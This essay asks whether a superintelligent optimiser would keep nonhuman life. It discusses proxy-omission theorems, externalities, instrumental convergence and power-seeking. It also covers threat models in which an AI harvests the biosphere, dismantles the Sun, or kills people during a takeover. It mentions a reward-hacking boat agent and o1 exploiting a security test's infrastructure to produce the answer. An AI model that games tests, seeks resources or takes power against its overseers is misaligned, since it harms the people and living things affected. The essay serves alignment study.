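# Would a superintelligent optimiser keep all sentient and nonhuman life? What maximising human-centred values does to those left out

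## What it means for an optimiser to keep or lose life

An open question in AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems good goals, is what would happen to living things that the goal leaves out. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is instructed to maximise human satisfaction, and it has access to a wetland that no human uses or knows about. Frogs, herons and dragonflies live there among reeds and mosses. Draining the wetland would free land and water for something that people enjoy, so the instruction gives the system a reason to drain it and no reason to leave it alone.

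The same question arises for farm animals, AI systems that might one day have feelings, the dead, and people whose wishes others have shaped by force. Each may have interests that the optimiser's goal does not include. Philosophers disagree about which of them have moral claims, and AI researchers disagree about whose interests to write into a goal.

### Optimisers and their objectives

An optimiser is a system that searches for the states of the world that score highest on some measure, and brings them about. The measure, called its objective or utility function, assigns a score to each possible state of the world. The searching half of this definition follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options internally and picks those that do well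 on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably holds water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Unlike a bottle cap, which only ever does that one thing, an optimiser does whatever scores best, including things its designers never thought of.

Somebody has to make the value specification, which is the choice of what the objective contains and whether to write it down or have the system learn it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. The first five start from the person the AI serves. Gabriel pointed out that an appeal to interests leaves open whose interests count, including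 whether those of nonhuman animals do.

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so a system tends to pursue a proxy, a simpler objective that stands in for the real one. Gabriel gives the example of an AI that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race. He warned that maximising even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous by the standard of the true objective. A theorem on proxies that omit relevant attributes gives conditions under which this happens.

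"Human satisfaction" may be a proxy in this sense, if the people who chose it would have wanted the wetland kept and forgot to say so. It may also be exactly what they wanted. The frogs lose the wetland in both cases, but better engineering would help only in the first, because only there have the designers made a mistake by their own standards.

An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its designers specified. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then put among blue doors, it may head for red objects instead, because reaching something red earned the same reward in training as reaching a door. An AI meant to protect animals could go wrong in a similar way. But the dispute over beings left out of the specified goal arises even if the AI pursues exactly that goal.

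Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, defined it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, but not omnipotent. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold. In November 2026, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the AI Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The AI scientist Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot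 drive themselves in all conditions. Whether a system counts as superintelligent matters little here, because the wetland is in danger from any system that can reshape land and water on a large scale and that people cannot easily stop.

### The factory and the fishery

In economics, an externality is an effect on someone whose gain or loss does not enter the decision-maker's calculation. For example, a paint factory might let its waste run into a river. Each extra tonne of paint brings the owner £100 in profit and costs a fishery downstream £150 in dead fish. The owner makes the tonne because the fishery bears the loss, and the two businesses together end up £50 poorer. A tax of £150 a tonne would make the owner take this loss into account. So would a court that made the owner pay damages, or a bargain in which the fishery paid the owner £120 not to make the tonne.

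Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, applied the idea to AI. They call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. A recommendation system that keeps its users engaged while polarising a country can be directly aligned without being socially aligned. If a system is only directly aligned, outsiders matter only as far as its operator is altruistic.

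The concept of an externality fits the wetland case well. The superintelligence need not have anything against frogs, just as the paint maker has nothing against fish. It drains the wetland because its objective gives no weight to the frogs' loss. Externalities can also be positive, and a system that cleaned the air for people would clean it for herons too. Korinek and Balwit want externalities weighed rather than eliminated entirely, so a system that gave the frogs' interests their proper weight might still drain some wetlands.

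The comparison fails because a fishery can complain, sue, lobby or offer money, and a frog can do none of these. A human can sue on a frog's behalf, but only because some human cares about it. The size of the tax is also a problem, because economists commonly price a harm by what people would pay to avoid it, so a frog's death would count only as much as it matters to people. The widest group that Korinek and Balwit discuss is all of humanity, so a system could meet their standard even at that level and give frogs no weight.

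A government can also normally close the factory. But Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could thwart any attempt to block its top goal. If that strong assumption holds, nobody could impose the tax afterwards, and any correction would have to go into the objective before the system starts.

### Four ways of figuring in an objective

Some notation makes it easier to see where a frog could enter. Let h₁ stand for the satisfaction of the first person, h₂ for that of the second, and so on for all n people. The objective in the wetland case is then

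U = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

and the frogs' welfare, f, appears nowhere in it.

Designers could count the frogs directly by adding a term, so that U = h₁ + … + hₙ + w·f, where w is the weight given to frog welfare relative to human satisfaction. A positive w does not guarantee the frogs any water, because the system sends each litre to wherever it adds most to the total. If the next litre always adds more through people than through frogs, the frogs get none. Bostrom argued that if a superintelligence's benefits are vast enough, the exact division matters less than making sure that everybody gets a significant share, since even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life. His argument depends on everybody getting a share, which a small weight in the sum does not guarantee.

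The frogs could also count through someone else's concern. Suppose one of the n people is an ecologist who learns of the wetland and would be unhappy if its frogs died. Their welfare now affects her satisfaction, and therefore U, but they are protected only as much as she cares and only for as long as she does. Gabriel saw the same weakness in relying on present generations to care about future people. That care gives future people some weight, but it probably fades for the distant future, so he preferred to ground concern for them in their own value. Also, if the objective measures how satisfied the ecologist feels, a false report that the frogs are thriving scores as well as thriving frogs.

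Or the system might have a reason to keep the wetland as a means of filtering a town's drinking water. That reason lasts only until a cheaper filter is available, and it protects only the life that the filtering requires, which may not include the herons.

The remaining possibility is to maximise U on condition that the wetland stays undrained. Gabriel describes rights as side-constraints of this kind, which forbid doing certain things to an individual however much good would result. Under such a rule, the frogs' safety no longer depends on the price of water. But constrained optimisation, which Gabriel thought perhaps the most promising technique, requires designers to specify the constraints fully in advance, and a rule against draining would still allow a dam upstream. Systems also tend to respect constraints only approximately.

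These can overlap. Today, farmers keep a dairy cow for her milk, some people care about her, and welfare law protects her in many countries, but nobody counts her interests directly in the farm's accounts.

### Moral status and standing

Whether frogs deserve protection is a separate question. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Many philosophers hold that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough to make a being a moral patient. *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* (Baum and Owe, 2023) cites arguments that go further, holding that all living things have value of their own, and that ecosystems do too. That would include the reeds and perhaps the wetland itself. People still debate whether any nonhumans matter for their own sake, though Baum and Owe think this should not be up for debate. *Nonhuman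 Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) concedes that moral philosophy often attributes such value only to humans.

A being has standing when an objective counts its own interests or views directly, as the term w·f counts the frogs'. Standing depends on how the objective is designed, whereas moral status is an ethical question, so a being can have either without the other. A frog may be a moral patient but have no standing in any machine's objective. Conversely, a programmer could give a company's share price its own term, though nobody thinks a share price can suffer.

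Psychologists also study which entities people actually give moral consideration. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes the boundary around these entities as the "moral circle" and notes that people routinely leave AIs outside it. People could mistakenly exclude entities that deserve moral consideration or include ones that don't.

In 2021, Owe and Baum surveyed how often AI developers and ethicists consider nonhumans. *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the summary on the website of their Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reports that 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles and 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence paid nonhumans no attention. These counts are five years old. They also cover only what people wrote, which is weak evidence of how AI systems behave because a published principle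 can differ greatly from a system's objective.

Tse and colleagues (2025), as reported in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), argue more directly that the main methods for aligning language models, such as training on human ratings, take no account of animals at all. That may overstate the effect on models, since a model could pick up its raters' concern for animals. But animals would then count only because the raters cared about them, and would still have no standing of their own. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and calls for explicitly weighing human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals. Designers would still need some way to find out what is good for a frog, and Baum and Owe caution that techniques for inferring values from human behaviour may not readily work for nonhumans.

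### What "keeping life" could mean

Even if the designers instruct the system to keep the wetland's life, that instruction doesn't specify what counts as success. They might mean that these particular frogs survive, that their species survives, or that frogs' lives go well.

A system that cared only about species could drain a wetland and let its frogs die, as long as it kept a breeding population in tanks. Frog species already survive in the wild even though most tadpoles die before they become frogs, many of them eaten by birds. To keep every individual alive, the system would have to stop the herons from hunting and care for the animals itself, and the place would no longer function much like a wetland.

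Animals can survive in either sense and still be miserable. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on earth, and a great many spend their few weeks of life in crowded sheds. Conversely, a system that optimised only for how well lives go might let the present frogs die and replace them with happier creatures. Philosophers disagree about whether that would make up for the loss.

Losing a species also rules out more than losing an individual does, because new frogs will be born as long as the species lasts. A superintelligence might not be able to repair the damage. Genewein and colleagues include restoring biodiversity to pre-industrial levels among the things nobody can be certain it could do. The mosses and reeds presumably feel nothing, and it is unclear what it would mean for their lives to go well, or whether anyone should care about them for their own sake.

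### Four kinds of goal

The goals that people have proposed for a superintelligence, or warned against, mostly fall into four kinds.

Some optimisers are indifferent to life. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its goal includes neither people nor frogs, and both are made of material and take up room that it could use.

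If an optimiser's goal counts only humans, as in the wetland case, the survival of other life depends on whether humans care about it, whether it is useful, or whether rules protect it. The forum post *Moral Alignment* describes an AI that is aligned with human goals and ignores farmed animals, shrimp and insects, because many humans do not seem to care much about their condition. The goal may also count only some humans. Bostrom warned against a superintelligence built to serve only its creators or whoever commissioned it.

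Other proposals start from what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Frogs have no standing under this kind of goal either, but they could fare quite differently, since better-informed people might care about frogs much more than people do now, though they also might not.

The last kind of goal counts the welfare of every sentient being. Act utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. Gabriel notes that this theory has much the same structure as a machine that learns by maximising reward, so it may be easier to build in than theories based on rights. Such a goal would give standing to frogs and to any AI system that could feel, but not to the reeds, and the wetland would count only for what it did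 for the animals living in it.

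## What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

All four kinds of goal leave something out, even if it is only the reeds. Several researchers have argued that an optimiser would harm whatever its objective leaves out, even without aiming to, because those things take up land, water and energy that it could use to pursue the objective.

The worry is older than AI. Economists call it Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a paper on such failures in several fields, opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials trying to get rid of rats offered a reward for every dead one. The number of dead rats was a reasonable measure of progress until people could earn money from them. People could then also collect the reward by breeding rats and killing them.

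In a 2009 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about superintelligence. He argued that human value is fragile, meaning that the loss of a single component could make the whole future worthless. He imagined a mind that has every human value except that it doesn't value subjective experience. It might keep making genuine discoveries in a universe where nobody is left to enjoy them. He thought more than one omission would be this bad, but not every omission.

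The AI researcher Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a system designed to keep a house warm as cheaply as possible might seal every window if its objective has no term for air quality.

### A model of omission

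Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved theorems about this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, such as how much housing there is or how clean the air is. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and the human's utility U rises whenever any of these numbers rises. Each attribute has a lower bound.

The human can't have more of everything, because the attributes share limited resources. The model represents this with a cost function C, which also rises whenever any attribute rises. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The human has to work through a robot but can't describe all L attributes to it, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J < L. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, passing only through feasible states, and raises the proxy as far as it can.

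Suppose 100 units of land are divided between humans, who have h units, and nature, which has n and always keeps at least one. The true value of a split is ln h + ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of either side's land adds the same amount of value, so an extra unit adds more value when it goes to the side with less. The best split is 50/50, which is worth about 7.82. But if the designers give the optimiser the proxy ln h, it converts land until humans have 99 units and nature has 1, a split whose true value is about 4.60.

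Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation in their model settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

To prove this, suppose the optimiser had settled on a state with two units of nature. It could take a little land from nature and give it to humans. The new state would be feasible and score higher, because the proxy goes up with h and doesn't depend on n. So the old state can't have been the best. The same argument works for any unmentioned attribute that is still above its lower bound.

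This argument assumes that every attribute uses some of the shared resources, so that cutting one back always makes room for another. The proxy must always reward more of what it includes, however much there already is. The optimiser must be able to cut back an attribute the proxy omits without also losing something the proxy includes. The proxy must also stay fixed until the optimisation ends. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adds that the theorem describes only the long run and doesn't estimate how quickly an optimiser would get there.

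The theorem holds even if nobody cares about nature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that the human cares about all L attributes, but Neth points out that their proof uses only the shape of the proxy and the cost function. The theorem therefore applies to the wetland whether the optimiser's designers forgot about it or never cared about it.

### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that reducing an attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake, since the attribute could be worth less than the resources it uses. In their second theorem, they identify when the loss becomes severe.

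The loss in the land example depends heavily on the lower bound for nature. If nature could shrink to 0.01 units instead of 1, the final state would be worth about 0 instead of 4.60. At 0.0001 units, it would be worth about −4.6. Because ln n falls without limit as n approaches zero, a small enough lower bound would let the final value drop below any given level.

The theorem gives the exact condition for this. It concerns the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least some level u, ignoring the lower bounds. This set must be compact, which means that it includes its own edges and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. A large enough change to the world in any direction then either breaks the resource constraint or brings utility below u. If the set is compact for every u, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility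 down to u or below, provided that the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, a robot could maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to u or above.

The states worth at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. The optimiser can beat that score by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding to a mentioned one, as long as the omitted attribute is still above the lower bound. Any state with a higher score lies outside the set, so it is worth less than u. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy ends up among such states.

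Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the condition follows from fairly ordinary assumptions. The main one is that each further increase in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. They illustrated this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but which optimises only two of these. Overall utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, and it eventually dropped below its starting point whichever two they chose.

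One of Neth's two objections to the second theorem is that it shows only what would happen if the lower bound were low enough, and the real one may not be. Suppose that 90 of the 100 units of land are barren desert, and that humans and nature have five units each. The true value is then about 3.22. An optimiser that maximises ln h would irrigate the desert and leave humans with 99 units and nature with one. True value would rise to 4.60, even though nature would lose four of its five units. Neth's own example, about happiness and beauty, has the same structure.

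His other objection is that the condition rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. There is plausibly a limit to how bad things can get, at least for a wetland, which can't get much worse once everything in it is dead. Proxies can do harm in such cases too, so the theorem leaves out many of the cases it should explain.

Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they are now. For example, if the land starts at 80/20, it is worth about 7.38, and no state with only one unit of nature is worth more than 4.60. The condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and it allows for a limit to how bad things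 can get.

But whether the real world meets the condition depends on how much the omitted life matters, which mathematics can't settle. Neth also discusses a weaker condition, that the best states keep at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum, and supports it with an analogy. If each attribute were a party bargaining over fixed resources, a good bargain would leave something for at least one of the parties that the proxy omits. The analogy fits frogs unusually well, since they are affected parties with no representative. It assumes, though, that frogs have a claim to a share, which someone who thinks that only humans count would deny.

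### Giving nature a small weight

Giving nature a small weight in the objective can preserve some of it, but how much depends on the formula. If the proxy is ln h + 0.1 ln n, the optimiser moves land from nature to humans until a little more land would add the same amount to the score on either side. This happens when 1/h = 0.1/n, so nature keeps about 9 units. If the proxy is h + 0.1n, which has the same weight, the optimiser leaves nature only the minimum, because each unit moved to humans adds 1 to the score and removes only 0.1, however little nature has left.

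| Objective | Land for humans | Land for nature | True value (ln h + ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln h + ln n | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| ln h | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| ln h + 0.1 ln n | 90.9 | 9.1 | 6.72 |
| h + 0.1n | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| h + 0.99n | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

So the mathematical form of a small concern for nature matters as well as its weight. Under the logarithm, each remaining unit of nature's land counts for more as the land shrinks, until taking another unit lowers the score. Under the linear objective, taking another unit never lowers the score, so even a weight of 0.99 saves no land.

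The frog term w·f in the wetland case has the same weakness, since it gives each unit of frog welfare a fixed weight. The logarithmic objective does guarantee nature a share if there is enough land, since a weight of w gives it w/(1 + w) of the total.

The objective h + 0.1n includes everything that matters but produces the same outcome as ln h. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't apply to it, because they cover only proxies that omit something. Neth criticises their model for this limitation, arguing that designers might know every attribute that matters but not how much each one matters, and so use an unweighted sum. This proxy would depend on every attribute and still be wrong.

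*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In the paper, f is the value that humans assign to each state of the world, and g is the value that an AI agent assigns to it. g is catastrophic for f if, for every starting point and every method of optimising, the expected value of f falls to its minimum across all states as the agent's power to optimise g grows without limit. The paper also defines a partial version, in which the expected value of f ends up at or below a chosen level η.

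Cross and colleagues' theorem about attributes concerns agents that value everything humans value but trade those things off at different rates. It assumes the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded. A combination is efficient if no attribute can go up without another going down. They proved that if any efficient combination is worth η or less to humans, some agent of this kind will drive the world's value to humans to η or below. If no efficient combination is worth that little, no agent of this kind is certain to do so.

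In the land example, every split that uses all 100 units is efficient, including 99/1, and the objective h + 0.1n leads there. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

Mentioning everything in the objective offers some protection, because an agent that values every attribute won't waste resources that could increase one of them. In the land example, it would never leave both humans and nature with almost nothing. Cross and colleagues found that such an agent can cause a total catastrophe only if the feasible combinations of attributes have a shape they describe as not very natural.

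### Objectives that are almost right

Cross and colleagues also studied errors unrelated to attributes. In their model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and humans and the agent each score every state between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the two sets of scores differ in at most a fraction β of the states. They ask how small β must be to rule out catastrophe.

If humans don't value all states equally and give none a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic agent can pass the test whenever β allows even one error. With N states, this means β is at least 1/N. To prove this, Cross and colleagues copied the human scores for every state except the worst, which they gave a score of 1. An agent with these scores agrees with humans about every other state but pursues the worst one.

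Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. Humans give a score of 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns (depending on which), and 0 if both turn, because they crash. An agent that agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a score of 1 would make the trains collide.

If humans consider some states perfect, a catastrophic agent has to make more errors, because it must wrongly score every perfect state as well as the worst one. Otherwise it might choose a perfect state. If there are P perfect states and humans use at least three scores, catastrophe is possible only if β is at least (P + 1)/N. People who would be happy with many outcomes can therefore tolerate a less accurate agent.

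These results are weaker evidence of danger than they may appear. Cross and colleagues emphasise that they proved only that catastrophic agents exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Training would be unlikely to produce an agent that agrees with humans about everything except the single worst state. By contrast, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, provided the theorem's assumptions hold. The case for expecting harm is therefore stronger when an objective leaves nature out entirely than when it includes nature but values it slightly wrongly.

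Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked instead how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for an extremely capable agent, if that objective depends only on outcomes. They showed that the amount grows with the number of bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes designers would have to list before reaching one the agent can bring about. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggested that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

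Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because someone who learns that draining one wetland is bad has presumably learned something about other wetlands. The researchers think the problem would remain even if agents could generalise, but they proved this only for the special case where outcomes fall into known groups, all outcomes in a group have equal value, and the values of different groups are unrelated.

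### When omission does no harm

Life that the objective omits can survive if one of the assumptions behind the first theorem is false. The simplest case is life that doesn't compete for anything the optimiser can use. Suppose that 30 of the 100 units are cliffs where nobody can build or farm. An optimiser that maximises ln h would take the other 70 and have no reason to clear the cliffs. The result is worth about 7.65, close to the best possible. But the optimiser would have no reason to protect the cliffs either, and could poison them with its waste. A more capable system can also find uses for more things, and whether a superintelligence would find anything useless is a separate question.

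Life may also survive because the optimiser needs it for something the objective measures. Suppose that wild bees pollinate the crops, so that the benefit people get from their land is h × n^0.1 rather than h. The logarithm of this is ln h + 0.1 ln n, the same objective as before. So an optimiser that counts only human benefit would keep about 9 units of nature for the bees, as if it gave nature itself a small weight. If someone invented a cheap pollinating machine, the optimiser would cut nature back to one unit.

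Leaving something out of the objective can also be harmless when optimisation is weak. If the land starts with 20 units for humans and 80 for nature, moving land to humans raises true value until the split reaches 50/50. True value then falls, but it stays above its starting level until humans have 80 units. An optimiser that stopped before that point would have increased true value, even though its proxy leaves nature out.

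Marklund and colleagues proved a general result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information designers provide, there is some proxy that, when optimised by some limited amount, gives better results than an agent that knows nothing. They point out that a humanoid robot running an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with a random objective could rearrange the whole world to suit that objective. Quantilisers and impact penalties are two proposals for deliberately limiting optimisation.

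Designers could also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can work if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the land example, this means maximising ln h while humans have less than half the land, and stopping at 50/50.

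Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He finds it more plausible to run the optimiser until things start to get worse and then switch it off, although this assumes that the system lets people switch it off and that somebody can tell when things are getting worse. Nobody would notice damage to a wetland that nobody knows about. Designers whose true value is ln h would never see a reason to stop, because by their measure things keep improving all the way to 99/1.

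## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave life alone

The theorem on omitted attributes assumes that anything the objective leaves out uses resources the optimiser could also use. Whether this is true of living things depends on what a superintelligence could do with them and whether it would have some reason to leave them alone. The simplest case is a goal unrelated to life, such as making paperclips in Bostrom's example.

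### The argument for destruction

Four premises lead to the conclusion that an optimiser with such a goal would destroy living things:

1. Matter and energy help to achieve almost any goal.
2. Living things contain matter and use energy.
3. Some living things could interfere with the optimiser's plans.
4. Nothing in the objective counts against removing them.

The claim about matter and energy belongs to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the thesis critically. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's thesis is that a few instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that most highly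 capable systems would have reasons to keep running, keep their present goals and gather resources. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips could make more of them if it kept running and had more steel.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere is worth harvesting whenever it yields more energy than the harvest uses. He was replying to the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with the biosphere because it holds very little energy compared with the Sun, and he said a superintelligence could take both. He recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre. On that figure, a solar panel on the same spot would collect as much energy in about ten days, so the land would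 be worth much more to the optimiser than the organisms living on it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a model. The universe consists of n regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among them, acts in each, and collects whatever resources its actions yield. Its utility is a sum over regions,

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

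where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is constant, so that nothing that happens there changes the total.

Suppose the wetland is such a region, and the agent can spend ten units of energy harvesting its reeds and peat and get twelve back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch" because it returns everything it uses and brings in something new. They proved that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent would otherwise leave alone never lowers its utility, provided the lunch uses only resources the rest of the plan left idle. If the two extra units allow any improvement elsewhere, the agent does strictly better by harvesting the wetland.

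The proof is easy, as they admit, and people who already accept Omohundro's argument may find it trivial. It also treats regions as independent, which real places are not. The proof does show that an agent of this kind will interfere with a region for even a small gain unless it has a reason to leave that region alone.

The premise about interference applies almost only to people. Soares pointed out that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the first may find it easier to kill everybody than to secure all its infrastructure against a rival. Frogs can't build a rival, so an optimiser that has just taken power has an urgent reason to deal with people but not to touch the wetland.

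The argument also applies beyond Earth. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a parable in which an AI burns the biosphere and then strips other stars, including those of young alien civilisations. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI might have no feelings of its own, in which case nothing would replace the experience it destroyed.

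### Loss as a side effect

Life could also die without the optimiser using any of it. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) gives the example of waste heat. Earth absorbs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Industry on the ground adds heat that the planet must also radiate away, which it can do only by getting warmer. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight, roughly a hundred times the energy people use today, would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C. Releasing 1% of the Sun's total output on Earth would destroy the surface within days.

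An optimiser that needs that much energy has to collect and use it in space. Drescher draws on a 2013 study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which self-replicating machines take the planet Mercury apart in 31 years and surround the Sun with collectors. Earth's sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three. Photosynthesis would then stop, and the surface would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. Nobody has built machines like these, and the timetable rests on assumptions about how fast they could copy themselves, but the damage doesn't depend on the speed. *On Eating the Sun* adds that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years and that mass-energy limits computation, so an optimiser might want to dismantle the Sun as well as collect its light.

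Machines also tolerate a much wider range of climates than animals do, so an optimiser that reshaped the climate for its equipment would probably make it unsuitable for all living things.

### Whether it would stop at enough

Thorstad doubts that we can infer what an agent would do from what would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that showing AI is likely to cause a catastrophe requires showing that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful.

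This doesn't help the frogs if the goal really is only paperclips, because the objective lacks the scruples that keep Thorstad out of the bank. His objection bears instead on how likely anyone is to build such a system. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He also thinks designers will no longer have to give a machine a bare formula, because language models understand a good deal of morality. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research, it refused. One refusal in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent with real power would behave, and the question was about harm to people, which is probably the easiest kind for a model to recognise.

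*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it has limited use for prediction. It is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would include a superintelligence without rivals.

Some goals can also be completed. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers, but even that goal is achieved once the machine has a proof. A system that stops when its work is good enough might never need the wetland.

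Yudkowsky gives several reasons why an indifferent superintelligence would not leave life alone in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one, and if that company stopped, a competitor would continue. An AI content with "good enough" might still build a maximiser to work for it, because the result would also be good enough. And if training produces a goal with a hundred parts, more energy can probably always help fulfil at least one part a little better.

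As evidence he cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test's own infrastructure, started the software itself and made it output the answer. That shows persistence at a task, but it is little evidence of whether a system would keep seeking resources once the task is done. His point about competition seems stronger, because it takes only one system that doesn't stop acquiring resources, unless the others stop it.

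### What it would cost to spare the Earth

A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance d has area 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². With R at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in two billion. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would let us have it. Yudkowsky answers that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Anyone who wants to explain why an AI would leave the sunlight alone has to say what it would get in return, or why it would care.

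His reply holds for an optimiser that gives life no weight. If an optimiser gives life even a tiny weight, its choice depends heavily on how much it would have to give up to keep life. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the AI's main loss from keeping people alive would be a delay to its expansion, probably of less than a month. He estimated that this would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. The loss would matter more to an impatient AI, or to one racing against others.

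The estimate of how much sunlight an optimiser would give up to spare Earth may also be too low. Because Earth moves, a gap in the collectors must either move with it or span its whole orbit. Drescher calculated that a permanent gap spanning the orbit would cover about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of a sphere of collectors, some 100,000 times the area of a gap that followed the planet. That is still only one part in 25,000, but collectors fail and drift, so somebody would have to keep clearing the gap for as long as anything on Earth was to live.

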